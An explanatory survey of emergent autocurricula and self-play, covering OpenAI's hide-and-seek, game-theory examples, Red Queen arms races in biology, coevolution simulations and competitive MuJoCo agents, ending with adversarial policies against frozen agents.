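# Emergent autocurricula and tool use from multi-agent competition

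## Self-play and autocurricula: the basic ideas

An autocurriculum is a sequence of learning problems that adapting agents create for one another, without a designer ordering them. The best-known example is a game of hide-and-seek between two teams of simulated agents. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for keeping them in view, and gave no reward for touching objects. Over several hundred million games, the hiders learned to wall themselves in with movable boxes, and the seekers learned to get over the walls with ramps. The teams developed six successive strategies in all.

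Explaining how such a simple reward could lead to forts and ramps requires a little reinforcement learning and game theory.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves by trial and error instead of copying correct answers. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. In most modern systems, the policy is a neural network that usually outputs a set of probabilities (such as 70% left, 30% right) from which the agent draws its action. One complete run, such as a game of Go or a round of hide-and-seek, is called an episode.

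Training aims to raise the return, which is the reward added up over time. In the usual formula, which Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, sets out, later rewards count for less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one when γ is 0.9, and about 90% as much when γ is 0.99. The choice matters for behavior like fort-building, because the reward comes after the work. In OpenAI's game, the hiders can move boxes undisturbed for the first 96 of an episode's 240 time steps, but they get no reward during that period.

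Policy gradient methods are a common family of methods for learning from returns. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, and a second network, the critic, estimates how much return to expect from each situation. Training then adjusts the policy to make an action more likely if it led to more return than the critic estimated, and less likely if it led to less. The agent plays the next batch with the adjusted policy. Baker and colleagues used a method of this kind.

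Nothing in the procedure refers to boxes or ramps. One weakness is that it can only strengthen things the agent has already happened to do. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) write in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that the more complex a useful behaviour is, the less likely an agent is to stumble on it, and until it does there is nothing to refine. An agent moving at random will sometimes bump a box, but it will hardly ever assemble several boxes into a closed shelter and lock each one.

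### Curricula with and without a teacher

Schools deal with this problem by ordering the material. Plaat (2020) remarks in *Learning to Play* that children start in first grade rather than sixth. The same approach works for machines, which can train on easy cases first and then on harder ones that build on them. Such an ordered sequence is called a curriculum. Somebody has to supply the order, however, and Plaat notes that in most training problems nobody has a ranking of examples from easy to hard. He suggests that this may have kept the method from spreading.

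Someone also has to keep supplying new problems. Samvelyan describes agents that train on a fixed set of tasks as hitting a "learning wall" once they have mastered the set, after which more training teaches them nothing.

Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in how well an agent's current policy does compared with the alternatives, and a curriculum as a sequence of challenges. A challenge can help an agent as well as hurt it, since an opponent's new habit may make a tactic work that used to fail. A researcher can control the curriculum by changing the environment on a schedule, but an autocurriculum needs no teacher because the changes come from other agents as they adapt.

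Textbook reinforcement learning treats the environment as fixed, so a good action stays good. When other agents are learning too, each agent's environment keeps changing. These changes produce the curriculum, but *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists this non-stationarity as a central difficulty of training several agents at once, because it makes training hard to stabilise.

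### Why a copy makes a good opponent

Self-play means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. The copies can have different roles. In hide-and-seek, one set of network weights controlled both hiders and seekers, and each agent acted on its own observations.

The main attraction of self-play is that the agent's opponent, a copy of itself, is about as good as it is. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, and w is the agent's chance of winning, the variance of the result is w(1 − w). This measures how much results differ from game to game. It is 0.25 when the sides are even and about 0.01 when the agent wins one game in a hundred. An agent that loses or wins nearly every game gets nearly the same reward whatever it does, so it can learn very little from comparing the results of its actions. Against a copy, the odds stay close to even as the agent improves, because the copy improves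 too.

Mistakes are also punished sooner in self-play. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent learns to exploit its own errors, which gives it a reason to correct them. They cite TD-Gammon, a program from the 1990s, as an early success. It was the first program to compete with human experts at backgammon.

DeepMind's Go programs are the usual evidence that the ordering matters. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from a database of 160,000 games by strong human players, and the version that played Lee took several months to train. AlphaGo Zero used self-play alone and overtook that version in 36 hours. Plaat attributes the speed to the curriculum, because AlphaGo Zero began against an opponent as weak as itself and met harder positions only when it was ready for them. This is plausible, but AlphaGo Zero also had a much simpler design than AlphaGo, which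 combined three networks and four training procedures, so some of the gain may have come from the design.

Evenly matched opponents do not guarantee progress either, since two beginners who repeat the same blunders are also evenly matched. Self-play supplies a suitable opponent at each moment, but whether the players improve over time depends on the game, and a very small game is enough to show how.

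### A penalty kick, with numbers

A simplified penalty kick in football is a zero-sum game, meaning that the two players' rewards always add up to zero and whatever one gains the other loses. The kicker aims left or right and, at the same moment, the goalkeeper dives left or right, with both directions given from the kicker's point of view. If they choose different sides, the kicker scores and gets +1 while the keeper gets −1. If they choose the same side, the keeper saves the shot and the rewards are reversed. Hide-and-seek has the same reward structure, except that agents are also penalized for going too far outside the play area.

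Suppose the kicker aims left 70% of the time out of habit, and the keeper, who has not noticed, dives each way equally often. Half the kicks go in. Once the keeper notices, diving left every time cuts scoring to 30 in 100, the lowest rate the keeper can achieve. Copying the kicker by diving left 70% of the time would cut it only to 42 in 100 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Diving left every time is therefore the keeper's best response, the strategy that does best against a given opponent.

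It is a best response to this particular kicker and to nobody else. Once the kicker adapts in turn and aims right, every shot scores. If each side keeps switching to its best response, play goes like this:

| | Kicker aims left | Keeper dives left | Goals per 100 kicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 50% | 50 |
| Keeper adapts | 70% | 100% | 30 |
| Kicker adapts | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Keeper adapts | 0% | 0% | 0 |
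| Kicker adapts | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Keeper adapts | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both at 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 50 |

After the sixth row, the kicker switches to the right again and the loop starts over. The last row is where the switching could stop, and it does not follow from the other rows.

A formula shows what is going on. Write p for the share of kicks that go left and q for the share of dives that go left. The scoring rate is

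S = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q + p(1 − 2q).

When the keeper dives left less than half the time, the term 1 − 2q is positive, and kicking left more often raises the scoring rate. When the keeper dives left more than half the time, the term is negative, and kicking left more often lowers the scoring rate. One player's learning therefore changes the other's problem, since the keeper's learning alone can reverse what the kicker should learn while the ball, the goal and the reward stay the same.

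At q = ½ the term vanishes, and the kicker scores half the time whatever the kicker does. Similarly, the keeper cannot change the scoring rate against a kicker who splits evenly. When both play 50/50, neither can gain by changing alone. A set of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. A player who departs from an equilibrium need not do worse immediately. A kicker who drifts back to 70% left against a 50/50 keeper still scores half the time at first, but a keeper who notices can exploit the change and reduce scoring to 30 in 100.

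In real penalties, players find it easier to kick across the body, towards their "natural side" (the left, for a right-footed player), and a keeper who guesses correctly often fails to reach the ball. *Game Plan* (2020), a study of what AI might do for football, drew on 12,399 professional penalties. When keepers dived to the kicker's natural side, players scored on 70.4% of shots to that side and 89.4% of shots to the other. With unequal scoring rates like these, there is still an equilibrium, but it moves away from 50/50. By the study's calculation, keepers should dive to the kicker's weaker side on 40.8% of kicks, and they did so on 38.5%.

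*Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) had earlier tested for equilibrium differently. A kicker who scores more often on one side should use that side more until keepers adjust, so at equilibrium the success rates on both sides should be equal. In the data they were statistically indistinguishable, and players' choices showed no dependence on their previous ones, which leaves an opponent no pattern to exploit.

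The neat result depends on leaving some moves out of the game. Bransen, Janssen and Davis (2025), in *Stop Guessing*, let the keeper wait and read the run-up before diving, and let the kicker watch the keeper before choosing a corner. At the equilibrium of this larger game, keepers dive late on 87.1% of kicks, whereas real keepers did so on 38.5%. Bransen and colleagues think this is probably because some keepers can't wait that long and still get to the ball, and some kickers can't change direction at the last moment. They also warn that their scoring rates may be biased, since the players who attempt the difficult options are probably the ones who are good at them.

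The gap matters for learning agents because choosing a strategy is different from being able to carry it out, a distinction Leibo and colleagues also make. An agent's best response may be "block the doorway", but the agent still has to learn the sequence of small movements that puts a box there. So whenever an opponent's change shifts the best response, the agent may also have to learn a new skill. Players in the stripped-down penalty have no skills to learn and can only adjust their percentages, whereas agents in a simulated room full of movable objects may have a great deal to learn.

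### What "emergent" means

Baker and colleagues call the hide-and-seek strategies emergent. In the narrow sense that is useful for autocurricula, a behaviour is emergent if nobody programmed it or directly rewarded it. Building a fort is emergent because hiders get the same reward whether a box or a fixed wall hides them. Grabbing and locking objects are not, because the designers put both into the agents' list of possible actions. Emergent behaviour still draws on what the designers supplied, which in every game also included at least three long boxes that work well as walls.

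Many writers also require emergent behaviour to be surprising. *Definability in the Real Universe* (2011) describes a test by Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère in which a system counts as emergent only if an observer is surprised because the link between its local rules and its overall behaviour is not obvious. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) finds that several fields connect emergence with novelty and unpredictability. But surprise depends on the observer. Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end when the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, and the two further strategies surprised them. A test of surprise might therefore count the last two strategies as emergent and exclude some of the earlier ones, although the same training under the same reward produced them all.

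Emergent behavior can still be explained. Once hiders are inside a closed shelter, a seeker gains nothing by chasing them around it but a good deal by getting over the wall. This explains fairly well why seekers learned to use ramps, even if few people would have predicted it at the outset.

In research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "emergent" has gained further meanings. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, find it used both for sudden jumps in ability as models grow and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) records a similar looser use, for whatever develops implicitly while a model learns to predict text, which is close to the sense that suits hide-and-seek. Krakauer and colleagues want a stricter definition that requires a new and simpler level of description,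 sufficient to predict what the system does, and they complain that "learned" would often serve just as well. Their objection is fair and also applies to hide-and-seek, where "learned without direct reward" describes the fort-building nearly as fully as "emergent" does.

Another use concerns groups. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses hide-and-seek as a case of agents pushing one another to acquire new abilities. It separately discusses abilities and goals that a large group of agents might have but none of its members has. Moving a ramp is an ability of the first kind, because the individual seeker has it.

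### Whether the sequence goes on

Players can learn very little from the penalty kick because each has only two options. Either they settle at 50/50, where neither gains by changing, or they keep cycling through the table above, as in rock-paper-scissors. Leibo and colleagues expect games with few strategies to settle near an equilibrium. In Go and chess, where the number of strategies is finite but enormous, they see signs that self-play can keep producing new ideas for a long time. Hide-and-seek falls somewhere in between. Baker and colleagues took its six strategies as a hint that competition in a rich enough world might produce complexity without a fixed end, but they conceded that their own environment would probably never produce a seventh. When does a sequence of strategies keep producing new behaviour, and when does it stop or repeat itself?

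## Arms races in biology and in early computer simulations, 1966–2004

Biologists have been working on a version of this question since the 1970s. When a predator gets faster, its prey are in more danger, and over many generations the prey may get faster too. Biologists call this mutual adaptation coevolution. Some of the first evidence on whether coevolution produces anything new in either species came from counting extinctions.

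### The Red Queen

Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, asked whether groups of organisms get better at surviving the longer they have existed. *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973) used the fossil lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups, according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. He plotted how many members of each larger group, such as the ammonites, had lasted at least a given time, with the numbers on a logarithmic scale.

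Most of the plots were close to straight lines, which on this scale means that the risk of extinction does not depend on age. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, writes the relation as

N(t) = N₀e^(−δt)

Here N₀ is the number of species at the start, N(t) is the number left after t million years, and δ is the extinction rate per million years. Half the species go extinct within ln 2/δ million years. If δ is 0.1, that takes 6.9 million years, and half of the remainder go extinct in the next 6.9 million. Because δ is constant, a species that has lasted 50 million years is as likely to go extinct in the next million years as a new one.

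This was surprising, because if natural selection keeps improving species, older ones should be safer. Van Valen answered that their competitors, predators and parasites improve as well. He argued that among species with a similar way of life, one species' gain is on average a loss to the others, so each one's surroundings get worse about as fast as it adapts. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place.

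*The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Occam's Typewriter, 2010) points out that Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis allows that species may improve over time. Their chance of survival still stays level because it depends on how they compare with everything around them. Similarly, an agent in self-play competes against copies that improve along with it, so its win rate doesn't show whether it is learning.

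Later tests of the extinction law have had mixed results. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, checked it species by species in fossil mammals and found the straight lines it predicts in all six of the largest orders. Among marine animals, however, older genera survive extinction events more often than younger ones. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, reproduce this pattern without assuming that any genus improves. Their model gives each genus a fixed toughness at its origin. Each extinction event mostly removes weak genera, so those that reach old age are mostly tough. With one adjustable number, which represents luck, the model's survival rates correlate at 0.95 with the real ones, and letting toughness grow with age barely improves the fit. The pattern may also depend on the period. *Multiple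 drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports no effect of age in stable times but a higher risk for old lineages during a mass extinction.

Even perfectly straight lines would not show what caused the extinctions, since climate and geology also kill species. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, adds that the Red Queen hypothesis is compatible with young species dying out faster, for example because they occupy small areas. The extinction data are therefore weak evidence for or against arms races. Solé describes a compromise called the Court Jester model, in which interactions between species matter most over short periods and physical changes over long ones.

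The evidence is better over short periods. One of Solé's examples is the water flea *Daphnia magna* and a bacterium that infects it, both of which leave dormant stages in pond mud. Decaestecker and colleagues (2007) revived fleas and parasites from successive layers and exposed fleas from one layer to parasites from others. The fleas caught infections more readily from parasites of their own time than from earlier or later ones. The parasites had been cycling, adapting to whichever hosts were around without becoming better at infecting fleas in general. The harm they did to the fleas they infected, however, escalated steadily over the same period.

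### How arms races end

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) gave biology its standard definition of an arms race. An adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, which evolves a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, runaway escalation may follow.

The two sides of an arms race may face unequal selection pressure. A rabbit dies if it loses a chase with a fox, but the fox only misses a meal if the rabbit escapes, so selection for speed is stronger on rabbits. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle. In *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, McLean, Herberstein and Kokko contrast it with the rare-enemy principle, which can favour the predator. If a predator is rare, most of its prey never meet one and gain little from a defence against it, while the predator has to catch prey all its life.

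An arms race can also advance in one respect but not another. Birds that raise cuckoo chicks have become good at spotting cuckoo eggs but are still bad at spotting the chicks. Dawkins and Krebs think unequal pressures may help explain this puzzle. They distinguish such asymmetric races, where the sides have different tasks, from symmetric ones, such as males of one species competing with one another. They doubt that symmetric races between different species matter much, because competing species tend to diverge into different ways of life instead of escalating.

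They list four ways a race can turn out. One lineage may drive the other extinct. One may reach its optimum and so keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a point, similar to a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains from a small change, as flowers and bees may have done. Or the race may cycle continuously, with no stable end.

### Rivals as a source of intelligence

Some biologists have suggested that human intelligence came out of an arms race within a species. Alison Jolly's *Lemur Social Behavior and Primate Intelligence* (1966), based on her fieldwork in Madagascar, helped lead to this idea. Lemurs lived in groups similar to those of monkeys but were much worse at handling objects. Jolly concluded that complex social life could come before cleverness with objects, and that primate intelligence had probably developed in response to social life.

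In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) argued that practical life is too easy to explain an ape's brain. Gorillas in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food and few predators, and chimpanzees could learn to fish for termites by trial and error or by copying others, without inventing anything. An animal that has solved its practical problems also gains nothing from being cleverer still. Social problems can keep rewarding intelligence because the other party is intelligent too and reacts. Humphrey compared social life to chess, where each player has to think through the other's possible replies.

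If animals that outwit others have more offspring, heritable traits that help them do so will spread, and the next generation will face cleverer rivals. Humphrey called this an evolutionary "ratchet". He did not think it could continue for ever, because social manoeuvring takes time away from finding food, and he expected that at some point arguments would take longer to settle than the animals could spare.

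Byrne and Whiten's *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988) developed the competitive side of the idea, emphasizing deception and manipulation. Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, from the 1990s, was broader and easier to test. Dunbar proposed that animals living in large groups need large brains to keep track of their many relationships, both friendly and hostile. He found that, among 38 primate genera, those living in larger groups had a larger neocortex (the outer part of the brain, involved in learning and memory) relative to the rest of the brain.

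The result has not held up well in larger samples. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared more than 140 species, while the older studies had used at most 43. They controlled for body size and for shared ancestry, since closely related species resemble each other and are not independent cases. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, but group size and mating system did not predict brain size once diet was included. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien suggests that fruit takes more thought to find and extract, and also supplies more energy to run a brain.

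A later reanalysis by Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, again found a role for sociality. They objected that the usual statistics treat brains as adapting instantly when a species changes its way of life. Modelling slow adaptation in 128 species, they found that diet, mating system and group size together accounted for about a third of the variation in brain size not explained by body size. Species with more complex mating systems tended to have larger brains, and leaf-eating species tended to have smaller ones. The results only partly support Dunbar's version, because group size itself had a small negative effect.

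Two recent tests outside the primates also gave conflicting results. Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, compared two wild populations of one cichlid species in Lake Tanganyika. In one population, the fish live on dense beds of empty shells with about six neighbours within half a metre, while in the other, the shells are far apart and a fish typically has only its mate nearby. Fish from the crowded population had brains about 17% larger at the same body weight, although both populations fed at similar rates. Comparing populations of one species removes many differences that confuse comparisons between species. But there were only two populations, and fish brains change readily during life, so the difference may not have evolved. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain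 size in cephalopods*, looked at 79 species of octopus, squid and their relatives. These animals are mostly solitary, yet have some of the largest brains among invertebrates. Larger brains were associated with living in shallow water and on the sea floor, but not with any measure of sociality.

All of these studies correlate brain size with ways of life, so they cannot separate competition from the rest of social living. González-Forero and Gardner tried to do that in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018). Their mathematical model follows how an individual divides energy among brain, body and reproduction over a lifetime. A bigger brain uses more energy but brings skills for obtaining it, either from nature or in contests with other people. Of the mixes of challenges they tested, the one that best reproduced human brain and body sizes was 60% ecological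 challenges faced alone, 30% ecological challenges faced in cooperation and 10% competition between groups, with no contribution from the competition between individuals that drives Humphrey's ratchet.

The percentages depend on the model's assumptions about how skill turns into energy, and a different model could give different ones. Separating social from ecological causes is also open to objection. In what Grabowski and colleagues describe as the strict form of the social brain hypothesis, large brains are an adaptation for solving ecological problems through social interaction, so the two causes work together. Still, the case that social life in general drove the evolution of human intelligence is stronger than the case that competition to outwit others did, and researchers who cite human intelligence as the product of an arms race are relying on the weaker case.

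### Evolving opponents in a computer

A computer simulation can run an arms race from the beginning and save every generation for inspection. Most early experiments used genetic algorithms, which start with a population of random candidates, score them, copy the better ones with random changes, and repeat. The scoring test normally stays the same, but in competitive coevolution a candidate's score depends on opponents that are also evolving.

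Danny Hillis tried this on a problem where he could check the answer. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the entries at two positions in a sequence if they are in the wrong order. The best human-designed network for 16 inputs used 60 comparisons. In *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (1990), Hillis first evolved networks without evolving the tests, and the best used 65 comparisons. He then added a second population of "parasites", each a small set of sequences to sort. Parasites scored points when a network failed on them, and with them the best network used 61 comparisons.

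The parasites helped in two ways. Without them, the population tended to get stuck on networks that sorted most sequences and had no easy way to improve. Once many networks shared a weakness, parasites that exploited it spread, and the networks had to change. The parasites also saved computing time. Fully checking a 16-input network takes 65,536 sequences of zeros and ones, but a decent network sorts nearly all of them correctly, so testing it on the hard ones is more informative.

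In *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (1994), Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to compete in one-on-one contests, where no complete test of a competitor's skill exists. Two creatures made of jointed blocks started on either side of a cube in a simulated physical world, and each scored by ending up closer to the cube than its opponent. Both their bodies and the circuits controlling them evolved. Some creatures grew arms that hooked the cube, some covered it with their bodies, and others shoved the opponent away. Having every creature fight every other took a lot of computation, and Sims got the most interesting results by pitting each one against the previous generation's best opponent. The experiment shows that competition can produce a variety of bodies and tactics from a simple reward, but it doesn't show whether a late champion would beat an early one.

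### Measuring progress against a moving opponent

The same score against current opponents at two different times does not show whether competing populations have improved. If pursuers catch half of their prey in generation 100 and half in generation 300, both sides may have improved a great deal, neither may have changed, or they may have gone through several strategies and returned to where they began.

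Cliff and Miller proposed a remedy in *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), a study of simulated pursuit and evasion. They saved the best individual of every generation and tested each one against the saved opponents from earlier generations. If the pursuers have made lasting progress, the pursuer of generation 300 should do well against all the old evaders, and usually best against the oldest. If the populations are cycling, it may easily beat the evaders of generation 200 but lose to those of generation 100. Plotting the results of all these contests on a grid shows the cycles as bands. The pond-mud experiment later applied the same logic to living parasites.

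The method is limited because all the old opponents come from the same run. A pursuer that beats all its past opponents may still lose to an evader whose style never arose in that run. Hillis could avoid this problem by testing a network on every possible input.

Nolfi and Floreano used such tests in *Coevolving Predator and Prey Robots* (1998), mostly to find out whether arms races happen at all. The predator had a camera, while the prey could sense only nearby objects but moved up to twice as fast. The predator scored by touching the prey, and the prey scored by avoiding contact until time ran out. Both sides improved at first, but then the populations tended to rediscover the same few strategies. When predators evolved a strategy that worked against one kind of prey, a different kind of prey did better, which in turn favoured another kind of predator, until the first kind of prey did well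 again.

Nolfi and Floreano point out that when opponents keep changing, an individual may do better with a simple strategy that its descendants can easily modify than with a complicated one that works against everybody, so the loop was not simply a failure of the algorithm. Selection favors individuals that beat their current opponents, whether or not they could beat those that have died out. Progress lasted longer when the prey had a camera too, which suggests that the loop arose partly because the robots had so few options.

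### Keeping old opponents, and keeping the sides matched

One way to discourage loops is to test new players against old opponents as well as current ones. In *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997), Rosin and Belew did this by saving strong players from past generations in a "hall of fame" and testing new players against a sample of them. A player that could no longer beat an old strategy scored lower as a result. They tested the method on Nim and three-dimensional noughts and crosses.

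They also changed the scoring to protect unusual skills. In their method, called competitive fitness sharing, beating an opponent is worth 1/n points, where n is the number of players in the population that beat it. If 20 players can beat one opponent, each gets 0.05 points, while the only player that can beat another opponent gets a full point. That player may survive even if it loses most of its games, which would keep its skill in the population.

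Testing against old opponents takes computing time, and the old opponents can come to outweigh the new ones. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolve programs against all previous champions and note that each new champion changes the task less than the one before.

A hall of fame does not prevent the other common failure, called disengagement. If one side becomes so strong that it wins every game, all the losers get the same score, however close some of them came to winning. Selection then has no differences in score to act on, and both populations drift at random. A learning agent in one-sided games has the same problem. Disengagement is likely in a lopsided game, because the side with the easier task tends to pull ahead.

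Cartlidge and Bullock proposed a cure in *Combating Coevolutionary Disengagement by Reducing Parasite Virulence* (2004). They stopped giving the top reward to the parasites that won most often. If x is a parasite's number of wins as a fraction of the most successful parasite's, its reward is

f(x) = 2x/v − x²/v²

where v, the virulence, is a number between 0.5 and 1 that the experimenter chooses. The reward is highest when x equals v. With v at 0.75, a parasite with three quarters of the leader's wins gets 1 point, while the leader gets only 0.89, the same as a parasite with half as many wins. Moderately difficult parasites therefore spread, and the hosts keep meeting opponents that some of them can beat. The drawback is that someone has to choose v, which puts part of a teacher's job back into a process meant to do without one.

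Stanley and Miikkulainen looked for the obstacle in the players' own neural networks. Most earlier work evolved networks of a fixed size, so evolution had to alter the connections that produced an old strategy to create a new one. Improving one skill could easily damage another. Their method, NEAT, starts with very small networks and lets mutations add neurons and connections, so that a new skill can build on an old one.

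In *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2004), Stanley and Miikkulainen tested neural networks that could grow as they evolved, using a duel between two simulated robots. The robots gain energy from food and lose it by moving, and when they collide the one with more energy wins. A robot has to judge when to forage, attack or stay away. To measure progress, Stanley and Miikkulainen kept a list of dominant strategies, adding a generation's champion only if it beat every strategy already on the list. Networks that could grow reached more advanced strategies than networks of fixed size. This is good evidence that the capacity of the players can limit an arms race. It is weaker evidence that strategies were not going in loops, because the list leaves out every champion that loses to an earlier entry, and most generations added nothing to it. The runs lasted 500 generations,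 too few to tell whether the improvement would have continued.

### Where the analogy with learning agents holds

Leibo and colleagues drew on both Humphrey and the arms-race literature when they described autocurricula in 2019. The comparison with arms races works best for the basic mechanism, in which one side's improvement changes what the other side needs to do. It also applies to failures, since an agent trained only against recent opponents can forget how to beat older ones, as the robot populations did.

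The comparison with evolution is weaker when it comes to goals. The designers of a game choose a fixed reward, as in hide-and-seek, where each team's goal never changes. Natural selection has no such target. Organisms leave descendants by being larger, smaller, faster or better hidden, or by living off others, and what counts as success changes with the surroundings. Some simulations have tried to copy this. Kumar and colleagues cite Tierra, a program from the early 1990s in which self-copying programs competed for processor time with no other reward, and parasites appeared that nobody had designed.

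As Dawkins and Krebs observed, competing species tend to diverge, and a losing species may survive by changing what it eats or where it lives. A losing team of hiders, by contrast, has to keep hiding from the same seekers in the same kind of room. This constant pressure may speed up learning, but it removes one of the main ways evolution produces variety. A game's physical world also usually stays within limits set by its designers, whereas in nature climates change and continents move.

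An adult human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, according to Grabowski and colleagues, and Humphrey expected burdens of this general kind to stop his ratchet. Hide-and-seek agents, by contrast, get no penalty for the size of their network or the length of their training, and the researchers pay for the computing. Researchers can also bring back any saved opponent, while in nature this is possible only in rare cases, such as from eggs buried in mud.

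## Fighting and football in simulated bodies, from 2017

Karl Sims evolved both the bodies and the behaviour of his competing creatures. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues kept the bodies fixed and used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to control them. They argued that agents can learn complex behaviour by competing, even in a very simple game.

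### Four games

Bansal and colleagues built four two-player games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in robotics research. In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face and each tries to be first to reach the line behind the other. In You Shall Not Pass, one agent runs for the line and the other tries to block it. In Sumo, they try to knock each other over or push each other out of a round ring. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. Each player's body is either a four-legged "ant" with eight motorised joints or a humanoid with 17.

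The winner gets +1000 and the loser −1000, and neither gets anything until the game ends. In Run to Goal and Sumo, both players get −1000 for a draw, even if two wrestlers simply avoid each other, so these games are not quite zero-sum. Some rewards also depend on how a player wins. A blocker that stops the runner gets +1000 if it is standing at the end but 0 if it has fallen. A successful goalkeeper gets an extra 500 each for touching the ball and finishing upright, because Bansal and colleagues found that these bonuses made its play look more realistic.

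### A temporary reward for movement

An untrained humanoid can't stand, so it almost never earns the reward for winning. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a reward for basic movement and gradually removed it. At time step t, the agent receives

r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t)R_t

Here s_t is the movement reward, and R_t is the result of the game on the last step and 0 on every earlier one. The weight α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or the first 1,000 in Kick and Defend. This is typically the first 10–15% of training. In Sumo, the movement reward has a bonus for staying upright and penalties for effort, hard impacts and distance from the centre of the ring, but no term that refers to the opponent.

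To see how much this reward shaped the final behaviour, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents that kept it throughout. These wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the centre. Goalkeepers learned to stay up but not to defend, and kickers carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it. The agents that kept the reward lost clearly to those whose movement reward had faded. Agents needed the movement reward to start learning, but they developed their fighting skills by playing to win.

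### What the agents learned

In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker learned to raise a hand, and the runner eventually learned to duck. Humanoid wrestlers developed a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In another training run, one wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Ants used their legs to topple each other. Kickers fooled the goalkeeper by moving quickly left and right before shooting, and goalkeepers blocked with their arms and legs.

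The evidence for these skills is mostly video, and it doesn't show how long competition would have kept producing new ones. In long runs, agents became specialised against one opponent, and their win rates swung back and forth as each adapted to the other. Bansal and colleagues tried training three agents in a pool, with each facing current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid from the pool beat the best of three trained separately, but for ants the pool made little difference.

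Training also depended on which versions of an opponent an agent faced. In Run to Goal, when two ants always trained against each other's latest version, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues drew opponents at random from older versions. They tested how far back to go by training four sumo agents with different ranges of opponents and having them play one another. The table gives average win rates, and many of the remaining games were draws.

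| Training opponents | Humanoid wins | Ant wins |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Newest fifth of versions | 40% | 36% |
| Newest half | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

Training only against the opponent's latest version worked worst for both bodies, but the best range of versions to train against depended on the body. Bansal and colleagues suggest that early humanoids make poor opponents because they fall over by themselves, while even an untrained ant is hard to move in a small ring.

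### Pushing a sumo wrestler

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether sumo skills were useful outside sumo. They put a trained humanoid wrestler alone in the ring, set its inputs about the opponent to zero and pushed it with simulated gusts of wind, which it had not encountered in training. A new gust came every 50 time steps and then died away. For comparison, they ran the same test on a humanoid that had been trained alone to walk.

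With the weakest gusts, the wrestler stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, and the walker for 179. With gusts three times as strong, the wrestler averaged 123 steps and the walker 95. This is good evidence that the wrestler's balance did not depend on having an opponent to react to. It is weaker evidence that competition produced the balance, because the wrestler was initially rewarded for standing near the centre, while the walker was rewarded for moving forward. A humanoid trained alone to stand still would have been a fairer comparison.

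### Beaten by an opponent on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to find weaknesses in the agents that Bansal and colleagues had released. They froze one of these agents as the "victim" and trained a new opponent against it, with a reward only for winning. Since the victim no longer learned, the opponent was learning a best response to one fixed player. It could play the victim any number of times but could not inspect its network. Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the victims had received.

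In You Shall Not Pass, the new blocker won 86% of games, while the blocker from the original training won 47%. The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. The original scoring gave nothing to a blocker that finished on the ground, which may partly explain why the runner had not learned to deal with one.

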